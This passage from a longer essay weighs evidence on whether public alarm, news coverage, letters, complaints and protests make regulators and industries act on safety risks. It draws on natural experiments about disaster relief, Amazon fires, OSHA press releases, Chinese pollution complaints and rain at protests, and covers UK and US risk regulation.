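The NRC is also changing how it licenses reactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published that summer. The planned changes to licensing and oversight would cover existing plants as well as new ones, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026). In October the NRC finalised its first major change to the reactor rules under Trump's order. The rule lets companies support an application with test results from government demonstration reactors, though they must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November the agency limited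 its independent safety advisers' work to new designs and the most significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

Much of what the earlier alarm produced survives, as Anthony Downs would have expected, including INPO, the simulators and a regulator separate from the government's promotion of nuclear power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the administration is interfering with the NRC's independence in setting safety standards, which was the main purpose of breaking up the AEC. It will be hard to tell whether the NRC's cuts make reactors less safe, because they apply to every plant, again leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

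## Natural experiments that separate public attention from the accident itself

The fall in reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island could have come from public fear or from the accident's technical lessons. Measuring how much coverage each accident received does not separate the two, because worse accidents usually get more coverage. For example, Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020) describes a study of 15 US extreme weather events in which policy change depended on both the number of deaths and the amount of media coverage. A flood that kills many people gives officials a reason to act even without media coverage.

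Economists have found natural experiments in the Olympic Games, the paths of storms, a sudden outcry over fires in one country, and a rule about which fines a regulator publicised. Each changed public attention for reasons unrelated to the danger. These studies all measure attention from the news or from many people at once, so they cannot test the individual version of fatalism. Experiments with single letters and complaints test that more directly.

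### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm that killed 250 people in India made the evening news. The US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received relief.

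Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this happened regularly, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news covered about one in ten of the disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to about one in five.

Eisensee and Strömberg measured competing news in two ways. The first was whether the disaster happened around the time of an Olympic Games, when the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day. The second was the number of minutes news programmes spent on their first three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson, those items took up more than 16 minutes of a half-hour programme. The severity of foreign earthquakes and floods should not depend on how busy American news is, and they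 confirmed that neither measure was related to the number of people killed or affected.

Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at another time. Busy news had a similar effect. When the top three news items took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance of coverage fell by about 4 points and the chance of relief by about 3.

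These figures can be used to estimate the effect of coverage itself. If busy news keeps 4 disasters in every 100 off the air, and 3 in every 100 lose relief as a result, then coverage would determine whether three of those four receive relief, an effect of 75 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg's own estimate, which combines both measures, is about 70 points, though an effect as small as 20 would also fit the data. The Olympic figures alone imply an effect of more than 100 points, which is impossible.

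The estimate of 70 percentage points applies only to borderline disasters, which made the news only if little else was happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received relief even without news coverage, and many small landslides would have received none however much coverage they got. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points.

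The calculation depends on busy news affecting relief only by crowding out coverage of disasters, but a political crisis might also distract the officials who decide on relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore repeated the calculation without the third of each year's disasters that coincided with the busiest news. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, although it became less precise. A slow news day seems unlikely to lead an ambassador to declare more disasters except through its effect on coverage.

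The study could not show why officials responded. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives. Politicians may also have wanted favourable publicity, or officials may have taken coverage as a sign that Americans cared about the disaster, and neither of these explanations requires the public to do anything.

This is good evidence against the political version of fatalism, but the decisions were cheap. For most of the period, declaring a disaster allowed an ambassador to spend up to $25,000, though more money often followed. Foreign disaster relief also has few powerful opponents, unlike a safety law that costs an industry billions, and it comes after the harm is done. The researchers left out plane crashes and other technological disasters.

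*Media, Demonstrations, and Public Good Delivery* (2016) raises the possibility that governments under media pressure move effort from one task to another without doing more in total. If that happened with disaster relief, television may have directed aid to the wrong places. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage must kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

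### Storms and local newspapers

Magontier (2020), in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*, studied protection against future harm. After the president declares a disaster in a US county, local governments can apply within a year for federal grants to protect buildings. After storms, more than half of the projects are tornado safe rooms. The federal government pays at least 75 per cent of the cost and rejects only about 2 per cent of applications, so the number of projects mostly reflects whether local officials want them.

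Local newspapers write more about a storm when it hits more of their readers. Two neighbouring towns might suffer the same damage but read different papers. If the storm hit 80 per cent of the readers of the first town's small paper but only 10 per cent of the readers of the second town's regional paper, the first town will probably see far more coverage, even though people in both towns learned the same thing about their buildings from the storm.

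Magontier calculated this overlap between storms and readerships for areas that shared a postal code, using the sales of 2,403 newspapers from 2010 to 2018. The overlap predicted coverage. When a paper's readership went from entirely outside the storms to entirely inside them, it published about 0.7 more articles with "storm" in the headline that year, nearly half the average number. He then compared areas in the same county and year to remove differences between counties in wealth, politics or the severity of the season.

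In areas that a storm had hit, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in coverage led to 54 per cent more protection projects. Because such projects are rare, this amounts to only about one extra protected property a year for every 22 areas. When coverage was average, a storm had no significant effect on the number of projects. Extra coverage had no significant effect in places that no storm had hit.

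More surprisingly, experiencing the storm did not by itself noticeably change what local officials did, even though they had seen the damage and could get most of the money from the federal government.

Magontier argues that officials were worried about home buyers. A new storm shelter shows outsiders that a town has dangerous storms, so officials who want to keep property prices high may prefer not to build one. Once newspapers have reported the danger, officials have less to hide, and a shelter reassures buyers. Several of his findings fit this account. Heavier coverage of a storm reduced home sales by almost 2 per cent. It affected protection projects most in places with many rented, empty or mortgaged homes. It also increased building work but not purchases of risky land, which are less visible to outsiders.

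Residents may also have put pressure on officials. Magontier doubts this because residents knew about the storm without reading about it, so he would expect them to have demanded protection anyway. However, a newspaper could have told them that grants were available or made their council look negligent, and his data can't rule out either possibility.

The study counts projects and does not measure whether later storms did less damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the grants, says each dollar spent on such protection saves six. If that is roughly right, the extra projects were worth the money, but a safe room saves lives only if a tornado comes and people reach it in time.

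### Fires in the Amazon

Araujo, Costa and Garg (2024), in *Going Viral*, measured the harm itself. Fires burn in the Brazilian, Bolivian and Peruvian Amazon every year and usually get little attention abroad. In August 2019, the Brazilian fires suddenly became world news. The Guardian's monthly count of articles about Amazon fires rose from 0 to 36, and the New York Times's count rose from 4 to 51.

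The number of fires in Brazil that year was about average. Araujo and colleagues could not fully explain the outcry, but they think the hostility of Brazil's new president, Jair Bolsonaro, to environmental protection probably contributed. Smoke darkened the sky over São Paulo on 19 August, which sustained public attention, but Google searches had peaked the day before. Bolivia and Peru had about as many fires for their area as Brazil did, but those fires attracted very little interest.

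This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between Brazil and its two neighbours. The numbers below, in fires per week for areas of equal size, are invented but produce the same result as the study.

| | Before the outcry | After the outcry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 100 | 39 | −61 |
| Bolivia and Peru | 90 | 40 | −50 |

Brazil's fires fell by 61 per cent after the outcry, but the rainy season was starting and would have put out many of them anyway. Fires in neighbouring countries, which had the same change of season without the outcry, fell by 50 per cent. For every 100 fires Brazil had before the outcry, a 50 per cent fall would have left 50. Only 39 remained, which is 22 per cent fewer. On the same scale, the neighbours' fires fell from 80 to 40, so someone who looked only at the period after the outcry would compare 39 with 40 and conclude that the outcry had made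 almost no difference.

The result depends on how many fires Brazil would have had without the outcry. The calculation assumes that its fires would have fallen by the same number as the neighbours' fires. If they had instead fallen by the same percentage, 56 per cent, about 44 would have remained, and the outcry would have prevented only 12 per cent of them. Araujo and colleagues also tried a Poisson model, which compares percentage changes, and found a reduction of only 6 per cent. They attribute the smaller figure to the model having to leave out places where the number of fires did not vary.

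Other checks support the main estimate of 22 per cent. Fires in the three countries had followed similar trends from 2016 to 2018 and until the middle of August 2019. The effect became slightly larger when the researchers subtracted the usual difference between the countries at that time of year. In July 2019 Bolivia had authorised controlled burning in two provinces that contain most of its Amazon region, which could have made Brazil's fire record look better by comparison. Leaving those provinces out shrank the main estimate but barely changed the one adjusted for the usual seasonal difference. The researchers found no sign that people had moved their burning across the border.

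Brazilian politicians responded within days. Members of Congress mentioned fires in the Amazon in only five speeches between 2001 and 2018, but in 16 between 21 and 29 August 2019. The federal government then sent fire brigades, some under military command, and banned agricultural burning in the region for 60 days. France had threatened on 23 August to block a trade agreement between the European Union and South American countries, and foreign investors with $16.2 trillion in assets signed a letter urging companies to protect rainforests. Bolsonaro's government may have been more concerned about this economic pressure than about the forest.

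Fires also became rarer in places that received no civilian brigades, so local governments and private groups probably contributed, although the military has not released data on its operations. Fires fell about three times as much in forest as on other land, possibly because people avoided burning where the government was most likely to punish them.

This study covers every step from public attention to reduced harm, under a government that had campaigned against environmental protection. But it examines a single episode and has only two comparison countries. The political and technical versions of fatalism are both wrong in this case, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

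### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

A study of US workplaces is more relevant to accidents at chemical plants and reactors. Each year OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they cover. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

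Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, and inspectors have visited both, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the first. Employers could not aim for a fine just below the cutoff, because OSHA had not announced it publicly, and fines did not cluster on either side. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, use the same cutoff to study whether publicity affects employees' reports of wrongdoing. They point out that OSHA did not introduce rewards or new protections for whistleblowers as part of the policy, so researchers can isolate the effect of the press releases.

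Johnson looked for the effect on other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, whose managers were likely to see the story. According to an earlier draft, Johnson (2017), inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at neighbours of sites fined just above the cutoff than at neighbours of sites fined just below it. OSHA's offices did not apply the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Each press release therefore prevented about 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or 1.7, violations per inspection, a 73 per cent fall from the 2.36 the neighbours would otherwise have had.

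Johnson's published estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The estimate in the 2017 draft was at least 40, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, and the published figure seems to include a much larger area. Johnson's 2022 slides show the effect extending to 50 kilometres, where a press release improved compliance three-quarters as much as inspecting every workplace would have. Press releases therefore seem to take very few resources for the improvement they produce, but they work only if OSHA also carries out inspections that find something to publicise.

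Violations might fall because of better paperwork, without any fall in injuries, so Johnson also counted the inspections OSHA carries out after a death or an accident that puts at least three workers in hospital. In the three years after a fine just above the cutoff, there were 0.13 fewer of these inspections among neighbouring sites in the same industry, 47 per cent below the average near sites fined just below the cutoff. The number of routine inspections did not change, so the drop was not simply due to OSHA inspecting less. Such accidents are rare, and if press releases had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. The evidence on injuries is therefore weaker than the evidence on violations.

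Press releases named the employer and described hazards, but managers improved at least as much on violations the releases had not mentioned as on those they had. This suggests that managers were not just learning what to fix. Johnson also argues against the possibility that they concluded OSHA was becoming stricter in general. The publicised companies already knew how strict OSHA was, and they too seem to have improved more than companies with similar fines and no publicity, although that comparison rests on a small sample.

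Johnson thinks employers were mainly afraid of their own workers. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at each later inspection of a neighbour in areas where unions were common, but had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Workers who read that a nearby plant is dangerous can demand changes at their own, but they need some bargaining power to get them. Areas with strong unions differ in other ways, including their laws, so unions may not be the whole explanation. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that the decline of both unions and local news could make press releases less effective.

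This is the best evidence of the four that attention can make an industry safer when the technical lessons are held constant. But the attention was mild. A typical story, about a poultry plant in Georgia that lacked standard guardrails, probably frightened few people outside the plant. Employers changed their behaviour to avoid bad publicity, and Johnson did not measure public fear. Other companies seem to respond to publicity too. Araujo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Campa, in which makers of consumer goods reduced their emissions when local newspapers covered them.

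### How quickly the effects fade

News coverage usually ends within weeks. The chance that American television will cover a foreign disaster for the first time drops rapidly over about 20 days, and Eisensee and Strömberg found that 85 per cent of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. Coverage of the Amazon fires lasted no more than two weeks, and political and public interest faded after a couple of months.

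The fall in Brazil's fires lasted a little longer than the coverage. Compared with the average in Bolivia and Peru, fires in Brazil were 60 per cent lower in the second half of September 2019 and 40 per cent lower from October to early November, when the season ended. Fires were more common in each of the next three years of Bolsonaro's presidency than in 2019, and there was no similar outcry in any of those years.

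At American workplaces, by contrast, the effect of a single fine above the cutoff showed no sign of fading in the three years that Johnson studied. Neighbouring workplaces had 0.55 fewer violations per inspection in the first six months and 0.79 fewer in the third year. Protection against storms took even longer. Local governments had to apply within a year, but approval took a year and a half on average, and completion took almost four more years, by which time newspapers had probably long stopped covering the storm.

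The type of response seems to explain much of the difference. Brazil's ban on burning expired after 60 days, and keeping fires down the next year would have required new action. A guardrail or a safe room stays in place without further attention. OSHA also kept issuing press releases, which gave employers who had read one a reason to expect more. The Brazilian case is compatible with Anthony Downs's view of what survives an alarm, because the government created very little that could last.

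In all four studies, people already knew how to reduce the harm. American officials had a relief budget, local governments could get grants for shelters, Brazil could send firefighters, and employers had written rules to follow. Attention made them more likely to use these remedies. None of the studies concerns the design of a new technology, where engineers may not yet know what would make it safe.

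## What one person's letter, complaint or protest adds

Someone could accept that news coverage changes what officials and employers do, and still decide not to write to a representative about reactor safety. Thousands of other people will write anyway, and one more letter will almost certainly not change the decision.

The letter may still be worth writing. Its expected value is the chance that it changes a decision multiplied by the benefit of that change, so even a tiny chance is valuable if the decision affects enough people.

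### The arithmetic of a small chance

Suppose 100,000 people campaign for a safety rule that would prevent 1,000 deaths, and together they raise the chance of its adoption from 20 to 30 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) That ten-percentage-point increase prevents 100 deaths in expectation, or a thousandth of a death per campaigner. If each person spends two hours on the campaign, it takes 2,000 hours to prevent one death, which is about a year of full-time work and which most people would think worthwhile.

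If the rule protects 100 million people equally, a campaigner's two hours reduce their own risk of death by about one in 100 billion, so Mancur Olson was right that self-interest gives them no real reason to join. He was wrong to think the same of generous people, because those two hours prevent about 0.001 expected deaths across the whole population.

A thousandth of a death is only the average contribution. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know what one more person would add, which could be very different. In the invented campaign, the chance of adoption might rise like this:

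| People campaigning | Chance of adoption | Chance that each person added since the previous row changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1,000 | 26% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 29% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 1 in 9 million |

The average is still one in a million, but each of the first thousand people adds about 60 times the average, and each of the last 90,000 adds about a ninth of it. For those late joiners, preventing one death takes 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work.

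Officials may also ignore small changes in how many people complain. Suppose a minister pays attention only when another full thousand letters have arrived. Then only the letter that completes each thousand has any effect, and it has the effect of the whole thousand. A writer who doesn't know how many letters have arrived has a one in 1,000 chance of sending that letter, so the expected value of writing is the same as if every letter had a thousandth of that effect.

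This reasoning fails if the writer knows the total is far from a threshold. If the minister will act only on a million letters and about 100,000 people are writing, one more adds practically nothing. It also fails if officials notice only whether anyone has complained, because then every letter after the first adds nothing. How much one more person adds therefore depends on how officials behave, which researchers have tested with experiments.

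### Emails and calls to legislators

In an early experiment, published in 2009, Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, randomly chose which New Hampshire state legislators would receive emails from constituents supporting smoke-free workplace bills. Bergan told MSUToday (2023) that the emails increased legislators' support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points, with an average of only three emails each. So few emails may have had such a large effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably hears from few of them.

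Bergan and Rick Cole then worked with a coalition that wanted Michigan to require anti-bullying policies in schools. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators randomly chosen to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

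The Michigan researchers also varied the number of calls, aiming for 22, 33 or 65 per legislator. Legislators who got more calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who got fewer. This would mean that the calls' considerable effect came entirely from the first 22. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of extra calls, and it didn't test the effect of a single call. Still, it suggests that a letter is more likely to matter on a bill that few others are writing about. Bergan expects smaller effects on famous or polarising issues, where legislators already know what their voters think.

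In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators would respond to information about public opinion without any lobbying. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A coding error led Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, to withdraw a later reanalysis's conclusion that legislators had influenced like-minded colleagues, making the true effect nearly twice as large. The error does not affect the original finding.

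Other attempts to persuade legislators have failed. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, none of which showed that lobbying increased support for a bill. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They co-sponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he was assigned to discuss with them, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support rose when a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information.

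In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and a trade association emailed legislators asking them to support education funding on Twitter, and hardly any did. These results don't contradict Bergan's, because the lobbyists offered expertise, while Bergan's callers showed legislators that their own voters cared. Camp and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Yan that found no effect from a call by an interest group's employee, but some evidence of an effect from constituents' calls.

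People who work in state politics are less enthusiastic about email. *Turning Out the Grassroots*, which draws on 21 interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, concludes that email advocacy is modestly effective under rare conditions and that personal contact by phone or in person still matters. An email takes so little effort to send that a legislator may learn little from a thousand of them about how much voters care.

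*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay recommending letter-writing campaigns, estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. The estimate is based on the two Bergan experiments, but it assumes weaker effects than they found and uses voting records to estimate how often a small shift would have changed the result. A message is much less likely to change the outcome of a vote than to change one legislator's mind, because most bills do not pass or fail by a single vote.

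If a letter to Congress takes half an hour, 2.2 million letters take 1.1 million hours. That is 1,100 hours per death prevented if the bill would prevent 1,000 deaths, but 110,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work, if it would prevent ten. The case for writing therefore depends heavily on how many lives the bill would save.

These figures are little more than guesses. They extrapolate from one issue in each of two state legislatures to a Congress whose members were each receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week by 2013. They also treat every message as equally useful, which the Michigan results give some reason to doubt.

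### Complaints about polluting plants

An experiment in China measured how complaints affected pollution itself. The government publishes hourly emissions from 24,620 major industrial plants, which produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Anyone can look up which plants are breaking the limits, and a third of the plants did so at least once in 2019. Local regulators decide how to respond to violations.

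Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly divided these plants into three groups. Between May and December 2020, when a plant in the first group broke a limit, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the plant itself. For the second group, they posted a nearly identical complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. For the control group, they did not complain. About 15 volunteers worked on an average day, and the project filed 2,941 complaints in all.

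Private complaints cut violations by about 24 per cent compared with the control group, and public ones by about 62 per cent. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent and of a common measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent. The effects of private complaints on both were much smaller and could have been due to chance. Most large plants already had the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy, so regulators could get quick results by making them run it.

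The researchers also hired a marketing firm to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators were then 40 per cent more likely to reply and nearly 65 per cent more likely to inspect the plant. Officials responded to even this small increase, so someone who only shared a complaint probably added something.

Regulators probably respond more to public complaints than to private ones because they fear unrest. A public complaint might spread, unlike a call to a hotline, which stays between the caller and the official. Regulators told the researchers that avoiding unrest was a key aim of their work, and several local directors had lost their jobs after pollution protests. According to the published version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* in the American Economic Review, public complaints seem to shift regulators' attention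 from economic growth towards preventing such unrest.

Regulators might have neglected other plants while they dealt with the complaints. To check, Buntaine and colleagues assigned 95 per cent of plants to receive complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. The remaining plants did no worse in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5 per cent lower in those cities, though the evidence is weak.

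This experiment is the strongest evidence against the belief that one person can't make a difference, since a few volunteers measurably reduced pollution at thousands of plants. An ordinary complaint probably achieves less. Graduate students had verified each violation from official data before the volunteers complained. Other citizens filed 271,859 complaints in the same period, but only 5,478 concerned specific violations by these plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water that nobody had traced to a source. Regulators elsewhere may also be less afraid of angry posts. The experiment covered routine pollution and did not measure accidents.

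### What each protester adds

Protests are harder to study because large crowds gather where many people already agree with the protesters. Rain provides a natural experiment. If two counties are equally likely to have rain on a given April day but it rains in only one, fewer people will turn out there.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used differences in rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held more than 500 rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican vote was about 7 per cent higher in counties that were dry on the day of the rallies than in similar counties where it rained. Each additional protester was associated with about 12 additional Republican votes, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 21.

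Members of Congress from districts where the rally day was dry also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of 24 that a conservative group scored. They can't simply have been learning what voters already thought, because the weather on one day is unrelated to voters' opinions. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people who met there went on to organise. Counties where the rally day was dry had more local organisers the following year, and about twice as many people at the next year's rallies.

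The estimate of twelve votes per protester is an average over everyone who stayed away because of the rain, so it does not necessarily show what one person's attendance adds. A rally with 800 people might start a local group that a rally with 400 would not, even if no one person's presence mattered much. Rain can also spoil a rally for those who do come and reduce newspaper coverage of it. If so, some of the effect came from the weather rather than the number of protesters, and the estimate is too high.

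Rain on the day of the rallies predicted the results far better than rain on hundreds of other dates, which makes coincidence unlikely. A similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did much worse on this check. *Do Protests Work?*, a review whose author had donated to a group that organises protests, reports that rain in six of nine periods outside the main protests also appeared to affect the election. The review therefore excluded the study from its combined estimate.

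The review also covers a study by Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) that bears more directly on safety. Americans held demonstrations across the country for the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. In counties where it rained that day, surveys later found less support for environmental spending, and babies born in the 1980s had more birth defects. Rain on other days did not predict either result. If the demonstrations caused the difference, they prevented serious harm to children a decade later. But that effect should have come through cleaner air or water, and of the five pollutants the study examined, only carbon monoxide clearly improved. The birth-defect result is hard to rely on without better evidence of that link.

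Most protests probably achieve much less than these. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the environment. The protests produced a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting or legislation. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd, which increased both legislative activity on racial issues and support for the Democratic Party. Researchers tend to study famous movements, so the Tea Party result may be a poor guide to what a typical protester adds.

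### From worry to action

All of these experiments tested something people did. The New Mexico experiment came closest to testing silent worry, since legislators there responded to opinions that most residents had probably never sent them. Even there, someone had to survey residents and give legislators the results, because officials can't respond to worry that people keep entirely to themselves.

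Making people more worried can make them less likely to act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph on how it would threaten the recipient's food supply or health increased concern about the climate but reduced the number of people who signed a petition, by 15 per cent for food and 13 per cent for health. Levine and Kline think that people who feel threatened become less willing to give their time and money.

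A personal request works better than a standard one. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han with members of a group campaigning for healthcare reform. Of those who received a standard email, 3.7 per cent signed a pledge, compared with 11 per cent of those whose email quoted their own earlier answers to a survey. Someone who is good at asking others may therefore add other people's signatures as well as their own.

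There is less evidence on other ways of acting. A single vote decides an election only if the others are tied, so researchers have to calculate its value rather than observe it. Donations seem to help people get access to officials. Kalla and Broockman tested this with a randomised experiment in *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*. The donors were not rich or well known, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, but they got access more easily than ordinary constituents.

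Researchers can't randomly assign people to devote months or years to a cause, so nobody has run an experiment on those who do. The evidence about them comes from case histories, such as those of the Colgan families and the activists who challenged reactor licences. Small groups like these can have a much larger effect per person. If 50 people raised the chance of a law by ten percentage points, each would add, on average, a 1 in 500 chance of changing the outcome. That is 2,000 times the effect of a campaigner in the invented example, though each person might also have to give 2,000 times as many hours.

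## Whether alarm matches the size of the risk, and what it costs when it does not

People who press officials to act may be afraid of the wrong thing, as many Americans were when they blamed a bomb for the crash of TWA flight 800. If this happens often, public alarm could change rules and spending without saving many lives. It could also cause deaths by leading people to take a greater risk.

### Nine British risks

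In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin examined why Britain regulated some risks tightly and largely left others alone. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* lists the nine they compared: attacks by dangerous dogs, radon in homes and in workplaces, benzene in the open air and at work, reoffending by released paedophiles, accidents on local roads, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, and benzene is a carcinogen in car exhaust.

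They tested three explanations. Governments might act only where markets and courts fail, because people cannot easily find out about a danger, avoid it or sue over it. Governments might instead follow public opinion, or serve whichever companies, professions and campaign groups are best organised.

No single explanation fitted all the risks. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999), an earlier paper on four of them, found that only the rules on dangerous dogs came close to what market failure would justify. For the other three, the state did more than that in some respects and less in others. Public opinion and organised interests both seemed to influence regulation, sometimes in opposite directions. The amount of media attention a risk received had little to do with how Britain regulated it, according to the summary of the book in *Risk, Regulation and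 Crisis* (Lodge, 2011).

That last finding only weakly supports the political version of fatalism, because it rests on nine cases and most of these rules had existed for years. Anthony Downs expected agencies to outlast the scares that created them. If he was right, a risk could be tightly regulated because of an old alarm but get little coverage today, and comparing coverage with regulation at a single point in time would miss the connection.

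Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after newspapers reported savage attacks, and critics still use it as the standard example of panicked lawmaking. The state had a good reason to act, because a pedestrian cannot inspect a stranger's dog or choose to avoid it, but the remedy was weak. The act banned pit bull terriers and a few rarer breeds, which caused only a small share of bites. Klaassen and colleagues (1996) compared one hospital's cases before the act and two years afterwards, and found no fall in dog bites.

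Officials under pressure may also protect themselves first. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) describes how British officials responded when public fear of released paedophiles grew in the 1990s. Family members pose by far the greatest risk to children, but the public debate was mostly about strangers. A 1997 law made the police keep a register of where offenders lived. Police, probation officers and social workers then shared more information. This probably helped them manage the risk, and it also spread the blame if something went wrong. They adopted written checklists, which many interviewees saw partly as a defence for officials if an offender committed another crime. Some councils refused to house ex-offenders. The government mostly kept the register secret, because vigilante attacks could drive offenders into hiding, where nobody could supervise them.

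Public opinion seems to have had more influence in the United States. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), the EPA had about 75 of its managers and experts rank 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained. The agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched this ranking. The experts ranked indoor radon near the top and hazardous waste sites much lower, but the public worried far more about the waste sites than about radon. The chapter *Public Risk Perceptions and the Preferences of Policy Makers* also cites public concern as a major reason why either the United States or Europe became stricter than the other in its regulation, along with what policy makers themselves wanted.

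### Airliners and private cars

In *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (2018), Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues compared the cost of federal safety rules with the number of deaths in each kind of transport.

| | Airlines | Buses | Private cars | Private planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 21 | 45 | 41,000 | 560 |
| Deaths per billion passenger miles | 0.038 | 0.26 | 9.09 | 30 to 160 |
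| Total cost of new rules | $6.4bn | $31bn | $63bn | $2.8bn |
| Cost of rules per death | $31m | $69m | $0.15m | $0.50m |

For each person who died, airline rules cost about 200 times as much as car rules, although flying was already about 240 times safer per mile. The Department of Transportation considers a measure worthwhile if it costs no more than about $9 million per death prevented. Waycaster and colleagues suggest that people demand more safety when somebody else is in control, as on an airliner or a bus, than when they are the driver or pilot.

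The 200-fold gap is a poor measure of waste because it is based on the cost per death that still happened, not per death that the rules prevented. If a rule made flying perfectly safe, its cost per remaining death would be infinite. The comparison also leaves out state and local measures such as seat-belt laws and traffic policing, which mostly apply to cars. The bus figure is probably too high, since a rule affecting several kinds of transport could be counted in full under each. The researchers did not measure public fear, so their explanation for the gap is a reasonable guess.

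In total, regulatory spending on private cars was ten times as high as on airlines, but it was spread over a very large number of deaths, so the government was spending relatively little on each one.

### Which disasters change the law

The Exxon Valdez spill and the accident at Three Mile Island each dominated American news, but only the spill ended a deadlock in Congress. Birkland attributes the difference to the oil's highly visible damage, whereas the effects of the reactor accident were intangible and politicians had already been fighting over nuclear power for years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with no votes against the final version. The act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones.

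After the Three Mile Island accident, the House voted to supervise reactors more closely but not to slow down nuclear power. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, reports that public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 per cent between the month before the accident and the month after it. In June 1979 the House nevertheless voted 235 to 147 against withholding operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits by 254 to 135, although the NRC had already stopped issuing them. It did vote to make the NRC report which reactors complied with particular safety rules, and it approved $5 million more for training inspectors by 350 to 10.

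A count of new laws therefore understates what followed the accident, because most of the reform happened inside the NRC and the industry.

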